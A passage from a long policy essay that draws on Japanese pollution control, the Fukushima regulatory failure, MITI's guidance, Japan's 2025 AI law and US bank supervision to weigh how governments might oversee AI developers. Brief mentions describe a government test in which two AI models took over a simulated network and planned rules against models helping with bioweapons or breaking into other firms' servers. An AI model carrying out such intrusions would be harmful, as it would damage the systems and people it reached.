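In Kitakyushu, a steel city, the pressure came from residents. Women's groups studied the pollution and made a film about it, and in response companies threatened to transfer the women's husbands to other jobs. The conservative mayor, Tani Gohei, originally thought pollution was the prefecture's responsibility. In the 1971 election he had to promise stricter controls to hold off a challenger with Communist support. The next year the city signed an agreement with 54 factories.

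Pollution complaints to local authorities across Japan rose from almost none in 1960 to more than 60,000 in 1970, according to the OECD's 1977 review of Japan's environmental policy. Between 1967 and 1969, victims filed what became known as the four major pollution lawsuits: two over outbreaks of mercury poisoning, one over cadmium poisoning, and one over asthma near the petrochemical plants at Yokkaichi. They won all four between 1971 and 1973. In late 1970, a special session of the Diet passed or revised 14 pollution laws and removed a clause that called for balancing pollution control against economic development. The government set up the Environment Agency in 1971.

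The results were impressive for some pollutants, as OECD figures show.

| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Sulfur dioxide in the air, average of 15 stations | 0.059 ppm (1967) | 0.024 ppm (1974) |
| Water samples with too much of a toxic substance | 1.4% (1970) | 0.2% (1974) |
| River samples that met the standard for organic pollution | 77% (1971) | 78% (1974) |
| Nitrogen dioxide in the air, average of 6 stations | 0.032 ppm (1970) | 0.041 ppm (1975) |

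Sulfur dioxide fell by about 60% in seven years, and much of the drop came before the recession of 1974–75. Factories mainly switched to cleaner fuel, and after the 1973 oil shock they also saved energy because energy had become expensive. Japan made much less progress where it had no crash program.

The initiative for pollution control came from outside MITI. Research that Mori cites in *Development and Environmental Policy under Neo-Corporatism* traces the measures to a fierce anti-pollution movement, and the Institute for Global Environmental Strategies also starts its account of Kitakyushu with public pressure. In Yokkaichi, conditions improved little until the court ordered companies to pay compensation in 1972.

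Once the pressure was strong enough, close ties to industry did help. MITI had begun to worry in the mid-1960s that pollution would turn people against its industrial plans. In Kitakyushu, its researchers sprayed a fluorescent tracer from a helicopter and used a wind tunnel to calculate how much each factory contributed to the pollution. One company repeated the wind tunnel test at its own expense and got the same result. Companies gave the city trade secrets about their fuels because they trusted its conservative government not to publish them. The largest steelworks accepted the city's demands and then persuaded the others. One factory changed its fuel even though it expected the change to halve its profits.

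This supports Johnson's view that Japanese officials dealt with pollution effectively once they made it a priority. The OECD found that they relied mainly on administrative guidance, negotiating with one plant at a time. It also found that strict demands sometimes led to technology that companies had lacked. Several carmakers, for example, met Japan's limits on nitrogen oxides from cars within a few years, though most people had thought this impossible. An AI agency should therefore be skeptical when developers say a safeguard can't be built, although one success with car engines doesn't show that every strict target is achievable.

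People in Kitakyushu could see and smell the smoke, and those who breathed it could vote out the mayor. The danger from an AI model may be invisible until somebody misuses it, and the victims may live in another country. An AI agency that waited for the kind of pressure that changed the city might get it only after a disaster.

### A safety agency inside METI

After the oil shocks of the 1970s, Japan expanded nuclear power to depend less on imported fuel. METI promoted the industry, and from 2001 its own Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA) regulated it. The Nuclear Safety Commission, in the Cabinet Office, wrote safety guidelines and reviewed NISA's work.

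After the 2011 accident at the Fukushima Daiichi plant, the Diet set up the Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission (2012), which interviewed 1,167 people. It found that since 2006 both NISA and the plant's owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), had known that a tsunami reaching the level of the main buildings, about 10 meters above the sea, could cut off all electricity. Without power, operators could not properly cool the reactors. NISA knew that TEPCO had done nothing to reduce this risk, but gave it no specific instructions. NISA also told the public nothing about its evaluations and kept no record of them.

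NISA handled earthquake protection in much the same way. New guidelines in 2006 led it to ask companies to recheck their old reactors. TEPCO learned that it needed many reinforcements, but postponed its own deadline from June 2009 to January 2016. It had made none of them on Units 1 to 3 when the earthquake came. NISA had left the work to TEPCO's initiative and accepted the delay.

NISA officials also told power companies that they did not have to plan for a complete loss of power at a plant, because it was unlikely. The officials then asked the companies to write a report explaining why. The Diet's investigators got evidence of this only by using their legal right to demand documents, after NISA failed to answer several requests.

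On March 11, 2011, an earthquake cut the plant's outside power, and the tsunami flooded the site to a height of about 14 meters, destroying most of the backup generators. Fuel melted in three reactors. The government ordered about 146,500 people to leave their homes, and 60 hospital and nursing home patients died that month from complications of the evacuation.

The investigation commission called the accident "manmade" and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO. It thought the root causes lay in how the system was organized, not in the incompetence of particular people, so replacing officials or renaming agencies would not be enough. It found that the industry had captured its regulators, partly because they lacked expertise. TEPCO knew more than NISA and could draw out any negotiation over new rules. Personal ties may have made the capture worse, since dozens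 of METI officials had taken jobs at power companies through amakudari.

NISA and the companies had also told the public for years that nuclear power was safe. A new safety rule would have suggested otherwise and might have helped people who were suing to close reactors. The Nuclear Safety Commission began work on new international standards for emergencies in 2006, but it too feared the public reaction, expecting that extra precautions would alarm residents and strengthen opposition to a plutonium fuel project. It was still working on the standards when the accident happened.

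The Nuclear Safety Commission's failure complicates the case against METI, because the commission was outside the ministry but still protected the industry's reputation. The investigators treated NISA's place in METI as an aggravating factor, and they put at least as much weight on secrecy, weak expertise and TEPCO's lobbying.

### The new regulator

The Diet passed a law creating a new regulator in June 2012, shortly before its investigators reported. The Nuclear Regulation Authority opened that September and replaced NISA and the Nuclear Safety Commission. It is attached to the Environment Ministry instead of METI, and the prime minister appoints its five commissioners with the Diet's consent. Most of its first staff came from the old agencies.

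The investigators wanted regulators to be independent of the companies, politicians and any body that promotes nuclear power. They also wanted a "no-return rule" without exceptions, barring anyone who moved to the regulator from returning to a ministry that promotes nuclear power. This mattered because MITI moved officials to new posts every two or three years, and an official who expects to promote reactors in his next job has a reason not to upset the industry in his current one. The 2012 law included such a rule but allowed exceptions in the early years.

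In July 2013 the authority introduced stricter standards for existing reactors as well as new ones. It expected reviews to take about two years, but many took far longer. Hokkaido Electric applied for approval of its Tomari 3 reactor in 2013 and received it in 2025. In November 2024 the authority formally rejected a reactor for the first time. It turned down Tsuruga 2, about nine years after the owner applied, because it could not rule out an active fault under the reactor.

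Power companies and pro-nuclear politicians complained about the delays, which kept reactors idle while Japan paid for imported gas. The authority didn't cause all of the delays. Some companies submitted poor geological data, and court rulings and local opposition also kept approved reactors from running. But because the authority was responsible only for safety, it had little reason to hurry.

Other critics doubt that the Nuclear Regulation Authority is fully separate from METI. In 2022 its staff met privately with METI officials about rules for older reactors before the commissioners had discussed them. The commissioners approved the new rules in 2023 by four votes to one. Unlike at NISA, though, the public could see that a commissioner disagreed and hear why.

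### The dual-mandate argument

Minamata and Fukushima are the usual kind of evidence for not giving promotion and safety to the same body. The argument has four premises:

1. The body is responsible for both an industry's growth and its safety.
2. The two sometimes conflict, because safety measures cost money or time.
3. Growth is visible and soon brings officials credit, while an accident that didn't happen brings them none.
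4. Officials give more weight to the results for which they get credit or blame.

Therefore, when growth and safety conflict, the body will tend to accept too much risk.

The argument predicts a bias, which may change only some decisions. Suppose a safeguard delays a product at a cost D and lowers the probability of a disaster by r. If the disaster would do harm H, waiting is worthwhile when

rH > D

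Officials who give the harm only a fraction w of its proper weight wait when

wrH > D

In the earlier example of a one-month AI delay, D is $400 million. If w is 0.3 and a safeguard prevents $5 billion of expected harm, the officials count it as $1.5 billion and still wait. If it prevents $100 million, they release the model, which is the right decision. They decide wrongly only when the safeguard would prevent between $400 million and about $1.3 billion of expected harm, so an agency with this bias could make sensible decisions for years.

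A regulator responsible only for safety may instead be too cautious. If it weighs harm three times as heavily as the cost of waiting (w = 3), it holds the product back whenever the expected harm is above about $133 million, even though waiting costs $400 million. Complaints that Japan's nuclear authority is slow are consistent with this bias but don't prove it.

Defenders of a combined ministry reply that officials who promote an industry understand it and have its companies' trust. They argue that a separate agency might ask for the wrong things and get evasive answers. Kitakyushu gives this argument some support, because companies that trusted the city gave it data about fuels that it might not have obtained otherwise.

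The nuclear case is a serious problem for this reply. NISA was inside the promoting ministry and had close relations with the power companies, but it still lacked expertise. Trust had led it to accept the companies' reasons for doing nothing. In Kitakyushu, officials had independent measurements of each factory's share, and the mayor faced an election. Trust seems to help when officials can check what companies tell them and somebody outside insists on results.

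The third premise can also change. Tani gained votes by being strict on pollution, so for a while the people who judged him could see both growth and safety. Governments could do something similar for AI by publishing how many dangerous flaws their testers found and how quickly companies fixed them. Officials would then get credit for safety before anything went wrong.

### AI bodies in commerce and industry ministries

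The American testing office is in the Department of Commerce, which also promotes exports of American AI. The UK AI Security Institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which wants Britain's AI industry to grow. Japan's AI Safety Institute is in an agency under METI.

A testing office that can't block a release has less room to repeat NISA's mistakes, but it still decides what to test and what to publish. Officials who want foreign governments to buy American models have a reason to keep quiet about a test that one of those models failed badly. Outsiders can't tell whether this is why the American office stopped publishing its reports. If Congress gave Commerce a regulator with power over releases, as several bills propose, the same conflict would affect decisions about whether to let a dangerous model reach the public.

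The British institute shows that a testing body can publish alarming results from inside a department that also promotes the industry. Its December report on the two OpenAI models that took over its hardest simulated network was unlikely to help the industry's image. The report was easier to publish because it had no automatic consequences. An agency whose findings could cost a company a month of sales would face much more pressure.

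Expertise is a weaker reason to keep promotion and safety in the same ministry for AI than it was for steel or chemicals. Staff who organize trade missions or subsidies for data centers don't know whether a model can break into a power grid. The evaluators who do know could move to another department and take that knowledge with them. Companies' trust would be harder to transfer, because testers in both countries rely largely on access that companies grant voluntarily. A company might be less open with an agency that could block its product, so a separate AI regulator would need a legal right to test models and see training records.

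### Governments as customers and investors

Governments can have a stake in an industry without a formal duty to promote it. Minamata depended on Chisso for half of its taxes, and a former manager of Chisso's factory was mayor when the first patients fell ill. A government that expects AI to pay for its pensions would have a similar reason to avoid bad news about AI.

Being a customer has mixed effects on a government's oversight. A military that runs an AI model on classified systems has a strong interest in its security, and can insist on protections that ordinary buyers can't get. But it also wants new models early, and the Pentagon tried to make Anthropic drop two limits on how its models could be used.

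A government that owns part of a developer also has a financial interest in it. The US government took a stake of about 10% in the chipmaker Intel in August 2025, and it could take a similar stake in an AI developer. Suppose it owned 10% of a developer worth $1 trillion, and a safety order cut the company's value by a tenth. The government would lose $10 billion on paper, and the official who signed the order would have to explain the loss to the Treasury.

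Yet Osaka's city government was the largest shareholder in the local electric company, and Fujikura reports in the World Bank Institute volume that the city controlled pollution from the company's power station without difficulty. Its shareholding gave it influence over the company, and it had a reason to use that influence for clean air because its voters had to breathe the smoke.

### Separate agencies, separate divisions and outside review

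A separate agency has its own leader and budget, and its disagreements with the ministry that promotes the industry are more likely to become public. The United States separated the two roles in 1975, when the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over safety from the Atomic Energy Commission, which had also promoted nuclear power. Separation doesn't help if the agency can only advise. The committee that identified mercury as the cause of Minamata disease in 1959 belonged to a different ministry from MITI, and its finding changed nothing for almost nine years. A separate AI agency would need the power to publish its findings and to delay a release unless a senior official overruled it in writing.

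A separate division within the ministry is cheaper and quicker to set up than a separate agency, and its staff can talk to the promoters every day. The risk, as with NISA, is that the division's head answers to a minister who also wants the industry to grow, so a disagreement can end in the minister's office without anyone outside hearing of it. To fix some of this, the head could have a fixed term and the right to publish test results without the minister's approval, and the ministry could bar safety staff from moving to the promotion side. With all of these protections, the division would be close to a separate agency, though still housed in the ministry.

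Outside investigators can discover what both the regulator and the company would prefer to hide. The Diet's investigators got documents that NISA had withheld, and recommended a permanent parliamentary committee to supervise the new regulator. They also wanted the regulator to keep and publish minutes of its meetings with companies, politicians and the ministries that promote nuclear power. An AI office whose staff talk to developers every week could follow the same rule with little effort, though it would have to keep security details confidential.

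The Diet's investigation began nine months after the Fukushima accident and took about six months. AI developers release new models faster than that, so a review of one model might appear after the company had replaced it. Reviewers could be quicker if they had standing access to test results and examined a few cases before the models were released. They could also check whether the agency had ever asked a company to explain why a danger was too unlikely to need a safeguard.

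## Politics and culture in postwar Japan, and Japan's AI law today

The Diet that investigated the Fukushima accident was far more assertive than the one MITI dealt with in the 1950s and 1960s. In those decades one party was always in power, legislators passed most of what the ministries drafted, and few people sued the government. If companies listened to officials only because of these conditions, companies in another country could ignore their government's requests even if it copied MITI's examinations, councils and guidance.

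Japan now provides a partial test of whether MITI's approach can transfer to AI. Its politics have changed a great deal since MITI's best years, and in 2025 it adopted an AI law that relies on guidance without penalties.

### One party in power

The Liberal Democratic Party (LDP), a conservative party close to business, governed continuously from its founding in 1955 until 1993. Passages from Johnson's book that Yang reproduces describe how the cabinet's bills became law. Officials drafted them, the LDP approved them, and officials then explained them and answered questions in the Diet. Most discussion outside the ministries took place in the deliberation councils, which numbered 246 in 1975. Even tax and tariff laws got little further scrutiny in the Diet.

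Johnson thought the Diet mostly legitimized decisions others had already made. But it also forced officials to look after farmers and small businesses, and sometimes to change policy, as it did on pollution.

The public broadly supported economic growth. In 1960, huge protests against a security treaty with the United States brought down a prime minister. His successor, Ikeda Hayato, promised to double national income within ten years. Ikeda had been MITI minister in 1959, when he disputed the mercury finding at Minamata. Voters remained bitterly divided over defense and labor, but MITI needed their agreement only on growth.

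Lawsuits seldom hindered officials. Japan had few lawyers, and Johnson observed that officials used guidance to do much of what lawyers do elsewhere.

These conditions mostly raised the right-hand side of the compliance rule from the steel dispute, C < pS + F. F, the value of officials' favor, is larger when a company expects the same party and ministry to stay in charge for decades. An American company that dislikes a request can hope for different officials after the next election. Japanese officials could also make credible threats because they had little risk of losing in court.

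Another condition lowered C, at least for the people making the decisions. Johnson thought it greatly helped cooperation that investors did not judge Japanese managers only on short-term profit. Sony's chairman, Morita Akio, complained that American executives whose bonuses depended on annual profit avoided modernizing their factories. An executive paid that way would have the same reason to resist delaying an AI model.

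### Who governed

Johnson believed that politicians held formal authority while bureaucrats actually governed. In *Japan's Political Marketplace* (1993), Mark Ramseyer and Frances Rosenbluth argued that LDP politicians controlled the bureaucrats. The party could block an official's promotion or veto a bill, and voters and companies complained to it when a ministry did something they disliked. Officials therefore proposed what the party wanted, so it rarely had to intervene. Ramseyer and Rosenbluth made a similar argument about judges, whose careers tended to suffer if they ruled against the party's interests.

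The Diet's voting record can't show whether officials or the LDP controlled legislation. Suppose officials want to pass 100 bills but know that the LDP would reject 15. They submit only the other 85, and all of them pass. The Diet appears to approve whatever officials propose, even though the party determined which bills reached it. Better evidence comes from cases in which officials openly wanted something that the party's supporters opposed.

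The best-known case is the Special Measures Law for the Promotion of Designated Industries, the bill that Honda hurried to beat. In the early 1960s MITI was about to lose its control of foreign currency and wanted new legal powers to replace it. Under the bill, officials, companies and banks would have agreed on plans for mergers and investment in industries such as cars, special steels and petrochemicals. Companies that followed the plans would have received tax relief, loans and protection from antitrust law. The bill's main champion was Sahashi Shigeru, who later confronted Sumitomo Metals as vice-minister.

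Banks did not want officials involved in their lending, and many business leaders feared a return to wartime controls. The cabinet sent the bill to the Diet in 1963, but the LDP did little to push it, and by 1964 it had lapsed without a vote. MITI then pursued some of the same aims through guidance, encouraging mergers such as Nissan's with Prince in 1966.

This favors Ramseyer and Rosenbluth on who set the limits, because MITI could not get a law that the party's main backers opposed. It favors Johnson on daily policy, since officials kept working toward mergers after losing the bill. Politicians and officials also overlapped. All three prime ministers from 1957 to 1972 were former senior officials, and one of them, Kishi Nobusuke, came from the ministry that became MITI.

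If Johnson is right, an AI agency mainly needs able officials and legislators who leave them alone. If Ramseyer and Rosenbluth are right, MITI was free to act because the ruling party expected to stay in power and could withdraw that freedom at any time. A party that expects to lose has less reason to give an agency such freedom, because its opponents will soon control the agency. It would rather write detailed statutes and procedures that bind the next government. Japan's Administrative Procedure Act fits this argument, since it passed a few months after the LDP's first defeat.

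### Did culture make companies comply?

A popular explanation for Japanese companies' cooperation is that Japanese people value consensus and dislike open conflict. If so, guidance might work badly outside Japan. Versions of this argument still appear in writing about AI. In *Japan's Hybrid Approach to AI Governance*, Yoshinaga (2025) connects Japan's preference for non-binding rules with *wa*, or harmony, and with a "strong culture of social accountability".

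Johnson thought the government had often induced companies to cooperate, and he objected that the cultural explanation is too general and discourages research. If cooperation is a Japanese trait, nobody needs to ask why companies cooperate at some times and not at others. He later added that a culture old enough to explain the economic miracle must also explain Japan's two centuries of isolation, the militarism of the 1930s and the defeat of 1945. South Korea and Taiwan also grew quickly under similar policies, but without the labor relations that many people regarded as a cultural secret of Japan's success.

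Research on lawsuits gives Johnson some support. In *The Myth of the Reluctant Litigant* (1978), the legal scholar John Haley pointed out that Japanese people had sued more often before the war than after it, which is hard to explain by an ancient dislike of conflict. He blamed the shortage of judges and lawyers, whose numbers the government largely controlled. The number of lawyers more than doubled in the twenty years after the government opened new law schools in 2004.

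The companies in earlier examples also acted largely in their own interest. Sumitomo refused the quota when it was costly and accepted it once MITI exempted exports, while small cotton spinners evaded the rules whenever they could buy cotton elsewhere. Culture may still have mattered. A manager who expects public shame for defying officials has an extra reason to comply, and that reason can be stronger in one country than another. But shame works through customers, colleagues and newspapers, so it should be weakest for a company with its managers, investors and most of its customers abroad.

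### Reforms from 1994 to 2014

In 1994 Japan changed its electoral system and campaign finance rules. Until then, several LDP candidates usually competed in the same district, so each needed money and favors for particular groups of voters, and many became advocates for a ministry. After the change, most seats were in single-member districts, where candidates depended more on party leaders.

A reorganization in 2001 merged ministries and put more politicians in their top posts. The Finance Ministry lost power after a financial collapse and several scandals. MITI gained responsibilities covering the whole economy and became METI, but its work shifted toward general measures such as better corporate governance and support for startups. A new council of ministers, business leaders and economists gave the prime minister more control over economic policy.

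From 2014, the prime minister and the chief cabinet secretary vetted appointments to about 600 of the most senior civil service posts. The staff of the Cabinet Secretariat, which coordinates policy for the prime minister, grew from 822 in 2000 to almost 3,000 in 2018. Companies also changed, investing more abroad, paying more attention to profit and depending less on the government.

By the time Japan wrote an AI law, it had therefore dismantled much of the system Johnson described. Politicians firmly controlled senior officials' careers, and the center of policymaking had moved from the ministries to the cabinet.

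### The AI Promotion Act

Japan seemed likely to choose binding rules in the first half of 2024, when both the LDP and the Cabinet Office's AI team recommended regulating the largest models. In 2025 the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, published *New Government Policy Shows Japan Favors a Light Touch for AI Regulation*, which attributes the change of plan to cooling enthusiasm for regulation in the United States and Europe and to the LDP's loss of its majority in October 2024, which made ambitious legislation harder to pass. Prime Minister Ishiba Shigeru said the government would start with guidance and take stronger measures if that was not enough.

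In MITI's time, guidance came from a secure government that preferred to avoid detailed laws. In 2025, the government relied on guidance partly because it lacked votes.

The Diet passed the AI Promotion Act on May 28, 2025, and it took full effect on September 1. Its main purpose is to get more people to develop and use AI. The provisions closest to oversight are Articles 7 and 16, which Nihon Jiji Shimbun's *AI Law Review Considers Safety Duties and Penalty-Backed Orders* (2026) summarizes. Under Article 7, businesses that use AI are asked to cooperate with national and local policy. Under Article 16, the government collects information about AI, analyzes cases in which its misuse has harmed people's rights, and gives companies guidance and advice based on what it learns. Neither article carries a penalty.

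Companies' duties under the Act are duties to make an effort, as CSIS's *Japan's Agile AI Governance in Action* explains. Officials who advise a company are supposed to respect its trade secrets and avoid asking for too much information. Inoue and Kamata (2025), in *Japan's emerging framework for responsible AI*, place the Act in a Japanese tradition of "regulation by guidance".

No single ministry leads AI policy as MITI once led industrial policy. The prime minister heads an AI Strategy Headquarters that includes every cabinet minister, and the cabinet approves a national AI plan. METI and the communications ministry publish voluntary guidelines for businesses on managing AI risks. Japan's AI Safety Institute, in an agency under METI, develops ways to test AI systems. Its July 2025 strategy paper gave particular attention to health care and robotics. Testing AI in those fields is quite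 different from testing whether a frontier model can attack a power grid.

The ruling party is also more prominent than in Johnson's account. The Liberal Democratic Party's *AI White Paper 2.0* (2026) describes the Act as the legal framework the party had proposed.

The deliberation council has changed less, and the government still has an expert panel that looks very much like one. Minutes from the Cabinet Office's *AI Strategy Expert Panel, Second Meeting* (2025) list 16 members present, including professors, lawyers, the head of the AI Safety Institute and people from Sony, NEC and the Tokyo AI company Sakana AI. None came from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, whose models create most of the risks that later worried the government.

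### What happened when officials asked

Japanese officials had made requests to AI developers before the Act. In June 2023 the privacy regulator formally warned OpenAI about how it handled personal data. The warning was not binding. Inoue and Kamata note that the regulator had taken no specific enforcement action by July 2025, while authorities in some other countries had imposed sanctions on AI companies.

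The government made two more requests soon after the Act took effect. In October 2025 it asked OpenAI to prevent its video generator, Sora 2, from infringing the copyright of Japanese anime and manga. In January 2026 it asked X to stop its chatbot, Grok, from producing sexualized images of real people without their consent. Both companies tightened their rules, but it is hard to say how much Japan's requests contributed, because copyright owners were also pressing OpenAI and several other governments were pressing X.

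In August 2026 the government also issued guidance for the whole industry, a set of principles urging AI developers to disclose how they collect training data. The principles cover overseas companies that offer AI in Japan, according to The Japan Times' *Government urges AI firms to disclose learning data* (2026). A company can follow each principle or explain why it does not. While the principles were still a draft, the Japan Association of New Economy, in its *Comments on the Draft Principle Code* (2026), asked which article of the AI Promotion Act they were based on and objected that companies could not tell what would count as a good enough explanation. Companies that received MITI's requests might have asked similar questions.

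Amber V (2026), in *Japan adopts new guidelines urging AI companies to disclose training data*, reports public skepticism about the principles because they are not binding. The Japan Newspaper Publishers and Editors Association had already complained, in its *Opinion on the Outline of the AI Basic Plan* (2025), that it had repeatedly asked AI companies to get permission before using news articles, without any improvement, and it called for a new law. Its failure suggests that shame alone had little effect on developers, but it does not show what a ministry could achieve, because the association has no power over them.

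The most direct evidence about Article 16 is brief and comes from a government working group's outline for revising the Act, published in November 2026. According to Nihon Jiji Shimbun's report of November 19, the outline mentions that officials had carried out investigations under Article 16 and that some companies had not cooperated. It does not name the companies or the investigations. At the group's first meeting, one member had said that voluntary information gathering was working in some places but not in others.

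These refusals are stronger evidence than a refusal to delay a product would be, because officials had asked only for information, which is usually a small burden on a company. But nobody has said whether the companies were Japanese or foreign, so the refusals can't show whether a shared culture makes a difference.

### Guidance gets penalties

The working group started in October 2026, about fourteen months after the Act took full effect. More capable models had increased the pressure for change. According to Japan Herald's *Japan to enhance global cooperation on AI risks*, by June 2026 the government was already revising, with Anthropic's Claude Mythos in mind, the national AI plan it had adopted six months earlier.

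On November 27 the expert panel outlined a bill to strengthen the state's authority and introduce penalties. Jiji Press's *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties* (2026) reports that the government wants to submit it to the Diet soon. Providers of advanced AI services would have a duty to make them safe and to report serious harm. IT Home (2026), a Chinese technology site relaying a Kyodo news agency report, says the required safeguards include making models refuse questions about matters such as making biological weapons and preventing AI from unexpectedly breaking into other firms' servers.

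If a company's precautions looked inadequate, the government would first recommend improvements. If the company ignored the recommendation, the government would issue an order, and would penalize the company only for disobeying it. The working group rejected direct penalties for how companies develop or use AI, and wanted to keep Japan's policy of promoting the technology. It also wanted the law to cover foreign services with enough users in Japan.

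Developers disagreed about how much regulation they wanted. At a hearing on November 11, Anthropic's Japanese branch called voluntary efforts insufficient and supported government supervision of frontier developers. Google asked the government not to impose rigid rules or any duties that apply before a product's release. SB Intuitions, a Japanese developer, worried that domestic companies would bear most of the burden if a law failed to reach foreign ones.

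Japan's government has long used guidance, and businesses there are used to receiving it. The government already wants penalties, which suggests that requests alone are a weak way to oversee AI, even in Japan. It may also be responding to more dangerous models or to laws in California and the European Union, so its wish for penalties doesn't prove that requests failed completely.

### Domestic and foreign developers

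Yoshinaga gives several reasons why companies in Japan tend to follow non-binding guidelines. They fear a damaged reputation, loss of government support and stricter rules later. Leading companies also sit on the commissions that write the guidelines, which makes them feel committed to the result. These reasons are strongest for a firm like NEC, which sells to the Japanese government and will probably still do so in twenty years. Yoshinaga thinks foreign companies also risk restrictions if they don't comply, but under the 2025 Act officials had no obvious way to impose them.

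The compliance rule shows what the proposed penalties might change. *Japan Gives Its AI Law Teeth* (Faisal, 2026) puts the maximum fine at 100 million yen, about $628,000, with up to a year in prison for individuals. In the table, S is this fine, which the company expects with a probability of 0.8. The other figures are invented, and all amounts are in millions of yen.

| Developer and request | C | F | Under the 2025 Act | With a fine (pS = 80) |
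|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese: answer questions about safety | 20 | 200 | Complies | Complies |
| Foreign: answer questions about safety | 60 | 30 | Refuses | Complies |
| Japanese: delay a model for a month | 500 | 200 | Refuses | Refuses |
| Foreign: delay a model in Japan for a month | 3,000 | 30 | Refuses | Refuses |

On these numbers, a modest fine is enough to get information from foreign developers but not to make anyone delay a profitable model. The threat of prison or public exposure could have more effect than the fine, particularly on a foreign company's staff in Tokyo. European penalties can reach 3% of a company's worldwide sales. For a developer with $14 billion in annual revenue, the figure Anthropic reported in February, that would be $420 million, more than 600 times the Japanese maximum.

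Japan could also restrict a service within its borders, but this would hurt the Japanese businesses that depend on it. MITI had the stronger position when foreign companies wanted to sell technology to Japan. The LDP's white paper warns against letting other countries control the foundations of Japan's AI, and a government that fears losing access to a model is badly placed to threaten its supplier.

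Regardless of culture, the United States has the advantage that several of the most capable AI developers have their headquarters, staff and much of their computing there, so its officials can reach them directly.

### American conditions

Other American conditions make guidance harder. A new president appoints about 4,000 people, including the leaders of most agencies, whereas a Japanese ministry in MITI's time had a politician as minister, one or two more as deputies, and career officials below them. American policy can also reverse quickly. President Biden issued a broad executive order on AI in October 2023, and President Trump revoked it on the first day of his second term. A developer that had worked to please Biden's officials had no reason to expect gratitude from Trump's. This reduces F.

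Americans also disagree about what AI policy is for. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, half of adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI, and only 10% were more excited than concerned. Many officials and investors care more about staying ahead of China. In Ikeda's Japan, companies, voters and the ruling party could all expect to gain from the growth MITI promoted. A request to delay an AI model immediately sets back one company, and some people doubt that the delay has any benefit.

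American courts are far more willing to intervene than the Japanese courts MITI faced, as Anthropic's lawsuits against the Pentagon show. This weakens officials' threats, but it can also help oversight, because a developer might hand over more secrets if it knows a judge would stop officials from misusing them.

Federal officials also can't promise a developer that satisfying them will satisfy California, whose frontier AI law provides for fines of up to $1 million. MITI could usually give companies a more complete assurance, although the local governments of Yokohama and Kitakyushu demanded more than the national government did. State laws may likewise demand more of AI developers when federal officials are too lenient.

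The United States could create substitutes for some of the Japanese conditions. Congress could fund an AI agency for several years at a time, and it could give the agency's head a fixed term and make most other posts career positions so that developers dealt with the same people after an election. Developers' boards could stop tying executives' pay to launch dates. Courts could hear urgent disputes within days, which would shorten delays while preserving judicial review.

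Nobody could deliberately reproduce the other conditions. No American party can expect to hold power for 38 years, and a government should not try to arrange that. Johnson himself later described Japan's system as "soft authoritarianism". The United States also cannot recreate a country with few lawyers, closed markets and richer economies to catch up with.

Agreement on a goal is the hardest condition to classify, because governments can encourage but not command it. Americans are unlikely to agree on how fast AI should advance, but they might agree that models should not help people make biological weapons or break into hospitals' computers, dangers that the US testing office and Japan's working group have both singled out. An agency that limited its requests to such dangers would need much less consensus than MITI had, but would have to leave many other disputes about AI to legislators.

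## Informal supervision backed by statute

Japan's plan to back official recommendations on AI with orders and penalties resembles how the United States has long supervised its banks. American bank supervisors settle most problems privately, through meetings and letters, but they can fall back on much stronger legal powers than MITI usually had. They also work in a country with many lawyers and frequent changes of government, so their record is evidence of how informal oversight works without the political conditions of postwar Japan.

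### How bank supervisors work

The Federal Reserve shares bank supervision with two other federal agencies, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. Each of the largest banks has a team of examiners who follow it all year, and some of them have desks inside the bank. They read internal reports, sit in on some meetings and question the people who manage risk. The law gives them access to the bank's records, whereas CAISI's testers see what developers have agreed to show them.

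Examiners rate each bank from 1 (best) to 5 on its capital, loan quality, management, earnings, ability to pay depositors on demand, and exposure to changes in interest rates and other market prices. They then give the bank an overall rating. Large banks' parent companies get separate ratings. A bad rating can raise a bank's insurance premiums and stop it from buying other banks. The ratings are confidential, and even the bank may not publish them, because news of a bad one could cause depositors to panic.

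When examiners find a problem, they send the bank's board a "matter requiring attention", or a "matter requiring immediate attention" if it is urgent. These letters are confidential and are not legal orders, but the board has to reply with a plan and a date. If the bank does too little, supervisors can ask it to sign a memorandum of understanding, which is still private and informal. After that, they can use formal powers under the Federal Deposit Insurance Act to order the bank to stop an "unsafe or unsound" practice, fine it or remove its executives. They normally publish these orders.

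A bank that contests an order gets a hearing before an administrative judge and can then go to a federal appeals court. In an emergency, supervisors can issue a temporary order that takes effect at once, and the bank has ten days to ask a court to block it. Few banks take a dispute that far, because they will deal with the same supervisors for years.

Close contact has the same drawback here as it had in Japan. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, why its examiners had missed so much. Beim's 2009 report described staff who deferred to banks, feared contradicting their bosses, and weakened their conclusions by seeking consensus. One employee had seen colleagues begin to side with the bank within three weeks of starting the job.

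### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank served technology startups and their investors. Its assets grew from $71 billion at the end of 2019 to $211 billion at the end of 2021. It put much of the money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose, and most of its deposits were above the federal insurance limit. On March 8, 2023, it announced a large loss on bonds it had sold. Customers withdrew about $42 billion the next day and were trying to withdraw another $100 billion when regulators closed the bank on March 10.

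Seven weeks later the Federal Reserve (2023) published a review of its own supervision. It put the bank's board and managers first among the causes, but also found that supervisors had underestimated the bank's weaknesses and not done enough to get the known ones fixed.

Supervisors had known about many of the problems for more than a year. Near the end of 2021 they issued six findings about how the bank planned for a sudden loss of deposits. In May 2022 they added three about its board, risk management and internal audit. That summer they lowered its management rating, and the bank lost its "well managed" status, which restricted its growth. They did not issue a finding on interest rate risk until November 2022. When the bank failed, it had 31 open findings, about three times the average for similar banks.

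The bank failed about sixteen months after the first of those letters, and supervisors never issued a formal order. They spent more than seven months preparing a memorandum of understanding, which is also an informal measure, and had not delivered it when the bank collapsed.

The bank's rapid growth was one reason for the delay. Until 2021, the bank belonged to a group of smaller banks with lighter supervision. The team that took over its supervision inherited good ratings and hesitated to lower them. According to the review, supervisors kept collecting evidence and looking for consensus after they knew enough to act. Staff also described pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to meet a higher standard of proof, though no written policy required it. According to KQED's report on the review, changes adopted in 2019 also contributed by exempting all but the biggest banks from strict scrutiny.

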